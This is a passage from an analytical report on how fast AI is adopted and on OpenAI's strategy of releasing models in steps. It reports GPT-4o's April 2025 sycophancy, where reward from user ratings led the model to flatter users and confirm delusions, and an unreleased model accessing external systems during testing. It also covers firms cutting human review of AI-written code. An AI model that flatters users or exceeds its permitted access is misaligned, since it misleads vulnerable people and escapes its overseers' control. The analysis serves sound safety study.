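Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still do much of the later work, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen for illustration, the formula is

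$$Y=\left[\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right]^{-1/3},$$

where $X$ is the code coming in, $H$ is human effort and $Y$ is the output. If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because everything then waits for the people.

The gap between 180% and 30% somewhat overstates the problem. Eastwood notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, since these cannot release software directly. The 30% comes from the two older kinds of tool, which together raised commits by 140%. The public data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Still, the study found little sign of a hidden boom. New apps became more common in several large app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

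Adoption was faster inside one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that output should double within a year. The firm measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the main code. Developers had unlimited access to commercial AI tools. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the firm labelled about 90% of them as AI-written, up from almost none before the announcement.

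That is extremely fast integration, but the 31-year figure describes a whole country's industry, and a single factory in 1905 could presumably also have changed its motors within a year. It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is an increase of about 50%, but two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero.

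Several details support the case for slow adoption. Output barely changed when the target was announced. It rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and doubled only after around nine months of use. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which could have been chance. Newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause, but the pattern looks a lot like the trouble with old factories. Most hospital software is closer to the older repositories. Falling prices did not make the AI cheap to use, because developers used so much more of it that spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

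The firm got around the human bottleneck mainly by having people review less. He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. Developers reversed more changes, but not a larger share of them. This is some evidence that quality held up, though the measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

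Other programmers describe the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, who reported that the extra volume of code can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up. One company, StrongDM, instructed its agents that humans must not review the code.

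Demirer and colleagues' figure of 0.25 therefore describes production while people still do the later stages, and a company can decide to stop using people for them. That decision would be harder for a hospital than for a software firm, because a hospital's mistakes injure patients and regulators may require a person to sign. Where neither reason applies, checking slows adoption only for as long as the company is willing to keep doing it.

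## How far AI has been adopted by late 2026

Programmers took up AI quickly, but figures for the wider economy vary widely. In August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from a few months earlier, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Safety plans depend on access (how many people use AI at all), intensity (how much of their work they do with it) and delegation (how much they let it do unchecked).

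### Most American adults now use generative AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the most useful survey on access. Every quarter they ask roughly 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) put the share at 39.4% in August 2024, and *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put it at 54.6% a year later. By May 2026 it was 62%, a figure also reported in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys.

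Those numbers overstate the growth. The 2025 article describes 54.6% as a rise of ten points in twelve months, which puts August 2024 at about 45%. The final version of the original paper also gives 45% for late 2024. On the revised figures, use has grown by roughly ten points a year since then.

Access may be wider than the 62% suggests, because some people won't think to count the AI inside their email or word processor. Regular use is much lower. The Stanford lab reports that nearly 90% of users use these tools every week but only a quarter do so every day, which works out to about 15% of working-age adults.

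### The comparison with the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming designed their survey to compare generative AI with earlier technologies. The US government's main labour survey began asking about personal computers in 1984 and about the internet in 2001. Deming told the Harvard Gazette, for *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, that his team had copied those questions and changed only the technology. Within two years of ChatGPT's launch, 39.4% of adults used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the PC took three years to reach the same level.

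AI was much cheaper to try than a PC, which Deming thinks is one reason it spread so quickly. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, and the reason for the short lag hardly matters for safety, since a fault reaches users just as fast when the tool is free. But someone who has opened a free website is probably less likely to keep using it than someone who has paid for a computer.

Generative AI's lead over the PC in speed of adoption is also smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* puts workplace use at 28% after two years, compared with 25% for PCs after three, so much of AI's overall lead comes from use at home. An earlier revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* called adoption at work "as fast as" the PC's, but the version published in *Management Science* in 2026 calls it faster.

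The more serious objection is that people use AI for only a small share of their working hours. Narayanan put the share at 0.5% to 3.5% on a World Bank conference slide headed "Adoption happens at human speed", repeating a figure from his essay with Kapoor. The range comes from the first version of a paper by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who combined it with a typical productivity gain of 25% per task to suggest that AI might raise labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. They called these estimates speculative, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*.

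The range has since risen to 1% to 5% of working hours in the revision and 1% to 7% in the final version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. The team's regular tracker now puts the share for late 2024 at 4.1%, above the top of the range Narayanan used. His figure was probably too low, but his point still holds, because 4.1% is only about one working hour in 24. To settle the comparison with the PC, we would need to know how many hours people spent at their computers in 1984.

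AI reached people faster than the PC or the internet did, though at work it spread only slightly faster than the PC. None of these figures show that people came to rely on AI sooner.

### More users, but few heavy ones

Since 2024, the number of people using AI at work has grown more than how much each person uses it. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the time they said it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all working hours.

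The St. Louis Fed concludes that existing users are relying on AI more, but *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that average weekly hours of use have stayed flat among people who use it at work. The published shares imply a small increase. If weekly users work average hours, they used AI for about 15% of their working time in late 2024 and 16% in mid-2026. This average could hide a larger increase among existing users, because new users who barely use AI would pull it down.

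Senior managers also use AI lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which of those they regularly used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI for something. But the highest rate of AI use for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

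This pattern could change fairly quickly. People with more experience of AI used it for more of their tasks, and those whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that people need to make the effort of learning to use AI only once, after which they try it on other tasks. If so, people could use AI for more of their work even after the number of new users stops growing.

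### Why surveys of firms disagree

The wording of a survey question can nearly double the measured rate of AI adoption. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has regularly asked firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. At first it asked about use in "producing goods or services", and Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions" instead, and the share jumped to about 18%. A law firm that used AI only to write its advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

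Just before the wording changed, reported AI use among firms with 250 or more staff fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer of 2025. One investment firm published a chart of the decline, which may have been a fluke or may have reflected uses of AI that the old question missed. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart and found that the share had reached about 30% under the new wording by February 2026 and 40.7% by October. Following an executive order, the bureau has since changed the wording again to ask firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", so the next rise or fall will also need careful interpretation.

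Estimates of adoption depend on whether a survey counts firms or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of the workforce. Most firms are tiny, and tiny firms use AI less. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reported that about 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their job. Some of them presumably worked at firms that had told the Census Bureau they didn't use AI. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found a similar gap in mid-2026, when 55% of employees but only 35% of firms with at least ten staff reported using AI. This suggests that employees may be using the tools on their own.

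Workers' answers about AI use depend on the question. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey from late 2025 in which 21% of workers said they did at least some of their work with AI. That is about half the share who said they used generative AI for their job, 41%. Someone who occasionally looks something up with ChatGPT might say they use AI for their job but not that they do some of their work with it. Microsoft's estimates, which rely on computer logs instead of surveys, similarly count a single visit to an AI tool the same as daily use, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

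Surveys of executives usually give the highest figures, perhaps because an executive will say yes if anyone in the company uses AI. Payment records give figures in the middle. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but the data cover only businesses whose payments go through Ramp, and those businesses may not be typical.

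There are at least three estimates of how many German firms used AI in 2026. The national statistics office found that 37% of firms with at least ten staff did, in Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The ifo Institute, an economic research centre, found 54.4%, according to The Munich Eye's *More Than Half of German Businesses Now Employ Artificial Intelligence*. The digital industry's trade association found 57%, in Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), although nine in ten firms it surveyed thought they were only getting started with AI.

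| Estimate | Country and date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US, early October 2026 | Firms using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, cited by Benaich | US, September 2026 | Firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, cited by the ONS | US, published 2026 | Firms whose executives report at least one AI technology | 78% |
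| Destatis | Germany, 2026 | Firms with ten or more staff using AI | 37% |
| Bitkom | Germany, September 2026 | Firms telling a trade association that they use AI | 57% |

The official surveys are probably the best guide to how many ordinary firms have adopted AI, because they use large samples and include firms with no interest in it. But when the Census Bureau asked businesses its detailed questions on AI, only about 10% replied.

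### Firms are adopting AI about as fast as they did the internet

Repeating one survey over time gives a better measure of the speed of adoption than comparing different surveys. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. At that pace, adoption would take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%, assuming it follows a logistic curve and every firm eventually adopts AI. Estimates from newer national surveys are almost the same.

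| Survey | Start | End | Implied years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 8.7%, 2023 | 20.2%, 2025 | 9.0 |
| ONS, UK | 12%, September 2023 | 35%, June 2026 | 8.8 |
| Destatis, Germany | 26%, 2025 | 37%, 2026 | 8.6 |
| Census Bureau, US | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 8.7 |

This is close to the roughly eight years that the internet and several consumer technologies took. By these measures, firms are adopting AI at a fairly ordinary speed for a digital technology. That speed would still leave little time for slow repairs. In October 2026, about 25% of American firms used AI. If someone had recognised a fault common to most AI systems that month, and the fix took three years, about 60% of firms would be using AI by the time it took effect, assuming adoption continued at its current pace.

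The agreement between the four surveys is slightly misleading, because all the estimates assume that every firm will eventually use AI. If only 60% of German firms ever do, the implied time falls from nearly nine years to about six. A separate British government survey also suggests faster adoption. It found that use rose from 16% to 32% in a year, which implies about five years (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). Its second round consisted of 3,503 telephone interviews (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). It isn't obvious why the survey's result differs so much from the ONS's.

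American firms have been good at predicting their own adoption over short periods. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed. Longer forecasts point to a slowdown. The Stanford lab reports that, on balance, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. However, most firms in the underlying survey of executives already use AI, so few are left to adopt it.

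Adoption also varies widely between countries. More than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI in 2025, compared with 9% in Cyprus, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links such gaps partly to the kinds of workers and firms a country has, and partly to whether managers encourage staff to use AI. Managers' encouragement can change quickly.

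### Few firms report letting AI act alone

Official statistics are weakest on delegation, the kind of adoption that matters most for several safety plans, because they rarely count agents with permission to act. The nearest American figures come from Bonney and colleagues, who asked firms what AI does to their workers' tasks. Two thirds of firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

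Other surveys also suggest that delegation is uncommon. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that 16% of American workers who used AI in the second quarter of 2026 used it to automate processes. Since 52% of workers used AI, that is about 8% of the workforce, and some of those automations probably still need a person's approval. Spicy Advisory estimates that about 7% of British AI users have AI agents, but this is a rough figure from a company that sells AI advice. In the ONS survey, only 10% of firms using AI said they used it extensively. That is 3% to 4% of all British firms with at least ten staff, though large firms were often unsure how much they used it.

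All these figures could miss unchecked use, because a firm can say that AI only assists its staff even after they have stopped checking its work. If the triage nurse presses "approve" while talking to the next patient, her hospital would probably still report that AI helps her. The software firm in He and colleagues' study kept its programmers while letting a growing share of changes through without human review. To detect this, survey designers would have to ask how often people reject the AI's suggestions or how long they spend looking at them.

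The evidence on dependence is somewhat better. The hypothetical hospital came to depend on its assistant partly because it stopped replacing nurses who left. Few real firms report anything similar so far. Tabarrok notes that when the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their staff numbers over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest were about evenly split between increases and decreases. In Britain, medium-sized firms were the most likely to report cutting staff because of AI, and just under 7% of them did. Most firms therefore still have the people they would need to work without AI, though staff numbers don't show whether those people are still in practice.

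### Fast and slow parts of the economy

Adoption looks fastest in software, finance and professional services. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries it tracks, the share was between 8% and 17%. Use varies even more by occupation. Bick and colleagues found that about 80% of computer programmers and personal financial advisers used generative AI at work, compared with 10% of licensed practical nurses and 8% of receptionists.

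Clerical workers use AI less than experts' predictions imply, even though much of their work involves text. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on private data and modest technical skills may hold them back. Adoption tends to exceed predictions in jobs where people have a lot of freedom in how they work. A financial adviser, for example, can probably start using AI to draft letters right away, without the manager's permission that a receptionist may need.

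Work that involves physical tasks has been slow to change. In June 2026, 13% of British construction firms used AI, compared with 58% in information and communication. The OECD found some of the fastest growth in industries that had lagged behind, with AI use among construction firms up 59% in 2025. That sounds dramatic, but growth of 59% from a low base may add only a few percentage points. (Driverless cars are an exception in that they hand a physical task over to AI completely, though only in certain places.)

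The share of American health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That put the sector above the average for all businesses, which at first sight contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous.

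But a clinic counts as using AI even if it only uses it to write letters. When Bick and colleagues asked about particular tasks, none of the workers who took biological specimens from patients or measured their physical condition said they used generative AI for those tasks. The survey would miss AI built into a scanner unless the workers knew about it. So health care can adopt AI quickly for office work while adopting it slowly for hands-on care. A hospital that based its safety plan on the sector's average would take too few precautions with AI that summarises patients' records and might prepare too early for AI in triage.

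In finance, too, many people use AI but fewer firms have adopted it. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that 33.9% of American finance and insurance firms used it in the spring of 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms. High-frequency trading automated decisions in one part of finance long before generative AI. If a bank now let an AI agent approve loans, it would be delegating decisions in a new area, but the sector's adoption rate wouldn't show that change.

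AI adoption in government is harder to estimate. The Census Bureau's survey covers only businesses, and Gallup doesn't list government among its three leading sectors. If Gallup's other seven industries include public employees, at most 17% of those employees use AI daily. Some agencies could still rely heavily on AI even if the average is low, and in 2026 the American military used an AI-enabled system to help strike targets in Iran.

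## Iterative deployment: releasing models in steps so that society can adapt

Iterative deployment works best when many people use AI and few depend on it. According to the surveys, that roughly describes most of the American economy in late 2026. In OpenAI's tenth-anniversary post, chief executive Sam Altman called the strategy "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard.

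### What the argument assumes

OpenAI made the case for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023 and restated it in *How we think about safety and alignment* in March 2025. Together, the two texts rely on five premises.

| Premise | Mainly about | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Capability grows in small steps | Capability | A new model can suddenly do things the last one couldn't |
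| Real use reveals faults that tests miss | Adoption | Users don't notice a fault, or they like it |
| Lessons from one model apply to the next | Capability | The next model goes wrong in different ways |
| Society adapts between releases | Adoption | Models arrive faster than institutions can change |
| Stakes stay low in the meantime | Adoption | People depend on a model before anyone knows its faults |

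OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, the company can learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, and it will face fewer situations where it has only one chance to get things right. But OpenAI also called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and said in 2023 that it would change its plans significantly if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits.

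The two texts say less about how fast people will change. OpenAI addressed this more directly in *AI progress and recommendations*, predicting rapid progress in capability but expecting daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" because "the way we live has a lot of inertia". Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI to electricity, which "did not transform every household overnight". These forecasts about people could be wrong even if every model is only slightly better than the last.

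### A small improvement can remove the last check

The hypothetical hospital group shows how this could happen. Suppose it sees 1,200 patients a day. A nurse's check costs $2 a patient and catches every mistake, while an uncaught mistake costs the hospital $100 on average, so checking saves money as long as the triage assistant is wrong more than 2% of the time. The supplier releases four models in turn, with error rates of 4%, 3%, 2.1% and 1.9%. With the first three, the nurses keep checking and no wrong rankings reach patients. With the fourth, which is the most accurate, the group drops the check to save $120 a day, and about 23 wrong rankings reach patients daily.

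Different hospitals would have different costs, so a whole country would probably change more smoothly than one hospital group. But if a regulator or an insurer set a single standard for dropping the check, the same release could let many hospitals drop it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues more generally that if AI isn't very useful while a person has to stay involved, removing the last need for that person is a very large change.

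Adoption can also jump without a large gain in capability. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) says that ChatGPT could answer simple questions when it launched, and that the company was "shocked by how quickly it was adopted". Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mostly because it set off a surge of use, interest and spending, and that this surge had little to do with whether AI was improving smoothly.

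The assumption that each model will be only slightly more capable than the last has also become less certain. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, said in 2025 that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would change so little between releases. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed several California bills, including some it had previously declined to back. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) attributed this to a "recent jump in capabilities".

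### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI first tried releasing a model in steps in 2019, with GPT-2. The model was too unreliable for anyone to depend on: it could write a few coherent paragraphs but then often descended into gibberish. When OpenAI announced it that February, it held back the full model for fear of misuse and gave a few news outlets a limited demo. Critics called the fears overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and then, months later, the full model, and little happened as a result.

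The 2025 text presented this episode as a relic of the old belief in a sudden AGI, which had led OpenAI to treat its systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had helped decide how to release GPT-2, and he accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports his reply in detail. Brundage said that the release already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. None of this, he said, depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. (OpenAI seems to have adjusted the passage. Mowshowitz quotes a wording in which the company "didn't release the model", and the current text says it "initially didn't".)

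Brundage was more worried about future releases than about how OpenAI described the release of GPT-2. He thought the passage put the burden of proof on people with concerns, who would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before OpenAI would act. OpenAI didn't go that far, and it wrote in the same text that it may limit some models to trusted users or secure settings. But it treated the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake that better theory would have avoided, and a company that learns this lesson will probably demand more evidence of danger before it is cautious again.

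The burden of proof matters more when adoption is fast. Under iterative deployment, much of the evidence about a model comes from people using it, so a company that waits for overwhelming evidence exposes many people to the model in the meantime. Delaying the release of GPT-2 had very little downside. Mowshowitz argues that the caution wasn't silly just because the model turned out to be harmless, since the point was to test it while OpenAI could still turn it off. He supports iterative deployment only if the company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop".

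### Five days in April 2025

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated its default model in April 2025, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential".

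OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to changes in training. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes that had each looked good alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings probably added to the flattery, since people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

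OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launching it. The automated tests generally went well, but none of those used to approve launches measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI sided with the users over its expert testers and launched the update.

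This counts against the premise that real use reveals what tests miss. The A/B test was real use on a small scale, and OpenAI mistook the effect of the fault for a sign of quality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had noticed the flattery before the launch and had set up a chat channel to discuss it. But the company changed its mind only after the launch, when users began complaining in public.

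OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company took about three days from launch to accept that there was a problem and about two more to respond, much faster than the three years that a drug typically took to go from first report to first withdrawal. Even so, OpenAI had finished the rollout two days before it acted. The company had expected a "fairly subtle update" and concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. By September 2026, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* was discussing whether a billion users might be a disadvantage. With that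 many users, a similar mistake could reach about twice as many people as it did in April.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI had gone back to a version from late March, although Altman had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. The March version was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. There had also been warnings about it in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a series of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the company's investigators were looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

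GPT-5, a less flattering default model, arrived on 7 August, more than four months after the March update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from their count how many of these crises ChatGPT caused, or how many a better version would have prevented. But the cases show that a feedback loop can work well on one problem while missing another. Users mocked the obvious flattery within hours, but someone whose delusions ChatGPT was confirming had little reason to complain.

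OpenAI learned that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much a year earlier. GPT-4o had been the default model throughout that year, so people's reliance on ChatGPT had changed considerably between major releases.

### Taking back a model that people are attached to

The April update was easy to withdraw because it was a few days old and OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. GPT-4o itself had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and brought the model back as an option for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February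 2026, 190 days after first removing it.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who ran a creative business called losing it without notice a "huge blow". *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment. Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which a company or regulator can change a model without provoking a revolt.

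We can't tell from either study how common these feelings were. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post. But a small group was apparently enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement notice that 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. If that refers to the 800 million weekly users the company had reported, it comes to about 800,000 people, not counting free users who missed the model but couldn't choose it.

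The protests are weaker evidence about emergencies, because OpenAI wasn't withdrawing GPT-4o over a newly discovered danger and could presumably have held firm if it had been. From September 2025, it could also act without removing the model, by having ChatGPT switch sensitive conversations to a different model regardless of which one the user had picked. There was still a milder safety concern. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, but it kept offering GPT-4o for six months.

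The second withdrawal succeeded because OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, made later models warmer, and waited until nearly everyone had switched to them. Even then it was incomplete, because versions of GPT-4o stayed available to software developers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also described people making their own replacements. A model can therefore be withdrawn after long use, but doing so took months, while the April rollback took days. A hospital that had stopped replacing triage nurses who left would need even longer, because it would have to hire and train new ones.

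### Would holding models back store up a larger shock?

OpenAI's main defence of releasing models early is that the alternative is worse. If a company keeps improving its models in private, the public eventually gets all the progress at once. Let $g$ be the rate at which capability grows inside the company and $T$ the time between releases. Each release then confronts the public with a step of size

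$$s = gT.$$

Suppose capability grows by one unit a month and the disruption from a release rises with the square of the step, because problems that arrive together make each other worse. A company that releases a model every six months causes three disruptions of 36 in 18 months, or 108 in total. One that waits the full 18 months causes one disruption of 324. The square is only an illustration, but smaller steps cause less total disruption whenever a step twice as large is more than twice as disruptive.

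This is a good argument if $g$ stays the same whatever the company releases. It fails if the company also stops improving the model while it waits, because then no shock builds up, though if rivals carry on, the shock will come from them. It also fails if releasing models speeds up research. If frequent releases brought in enough money and competition to triple $g$, the public would get steps of 18 every six months instead of every 18 months. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" for spending on AI. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, notes that several rivals had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months.

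The defence also depends on people adapting to each step before the next one. A hospital group that takes 18 months to change its procedures faces 18 months of progress in one step, however many models come out in the meantime. Alexander points out that if OpenAI wanted society to adjust gradually, it would release a model, then wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. Instead it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and was already planning to announce GPT-4.

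Alexander reconstructs some better reasons to hurry. An early AI accident might frighten governments into acting with five years to spare instead of five months. A careful company might also want to build a lead now so that it can pause later, when models are dangerous enough for the extra research to be worth more. He was sceptical, partly because leads had proved short and partly because the plan relies on companies actually slowing down when the time comes. There is now some evidence that OpenAI would slow down. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

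A shock can also build up after release, if people leave most of a model's abilities unused and then start using them all at once. OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and what people get from it a "capability overhang", and wants to close it. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) urges governments to help, and *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* (Simo) makes closing the gap the company's theme for the year. Closing it steadily could well be safer than letting it grow until a price cut or a rule change closes it in a month. But Osborne argues mainly from economic growth and Simo from market leadership, and neither is a reason to let people adapt first. The more OpenAI succeeds in closing the gap, the less it can rely on people being slow to change their habits to keep the stakes low.

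### When the next model arrives before the lesson

If people adopt AI quickly, iterative deployment produces more feedback, but the company may release the next model, and customers may build it into their work, before anyone has applied the lessons from the last one. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, a lesson that takes four and a half months to apply is about two updates late. The lesson about blatant flattery took only days to apply, which was soon enough, but the one about vulnerable users took months, and the April update went out while the March warnings were still new.

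Outside researchers work more slowly than OpenAI replaces its models. By April 2026, when Lai's study appeared at a conference, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and an earlier notice. Naito gave up on tracking users over several weeks because OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without public documentation, so nobody outside the company could tell which version people were reacting to. Customers also get little time between models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that business and education customers move to the newest models automatically, though they can keep some older ones for a limited time.

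The next model may also learn some lessons without anyone choosing them. People tend to publish the AI output they like, and developers train later models on text from the web. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) simulated this with a small model and three kinds of planning puzzle. They kept only the model's correct solutions, trained the next generation on them and repeated the process. After five generations, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles of each kind.

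They also proved that this filtering is a form of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that went wrong in April 2025. For a puzzle $x$ and an answer $y$, let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if someone keeps the answer and 0 if they discard it. A standard reinforcement learning method changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

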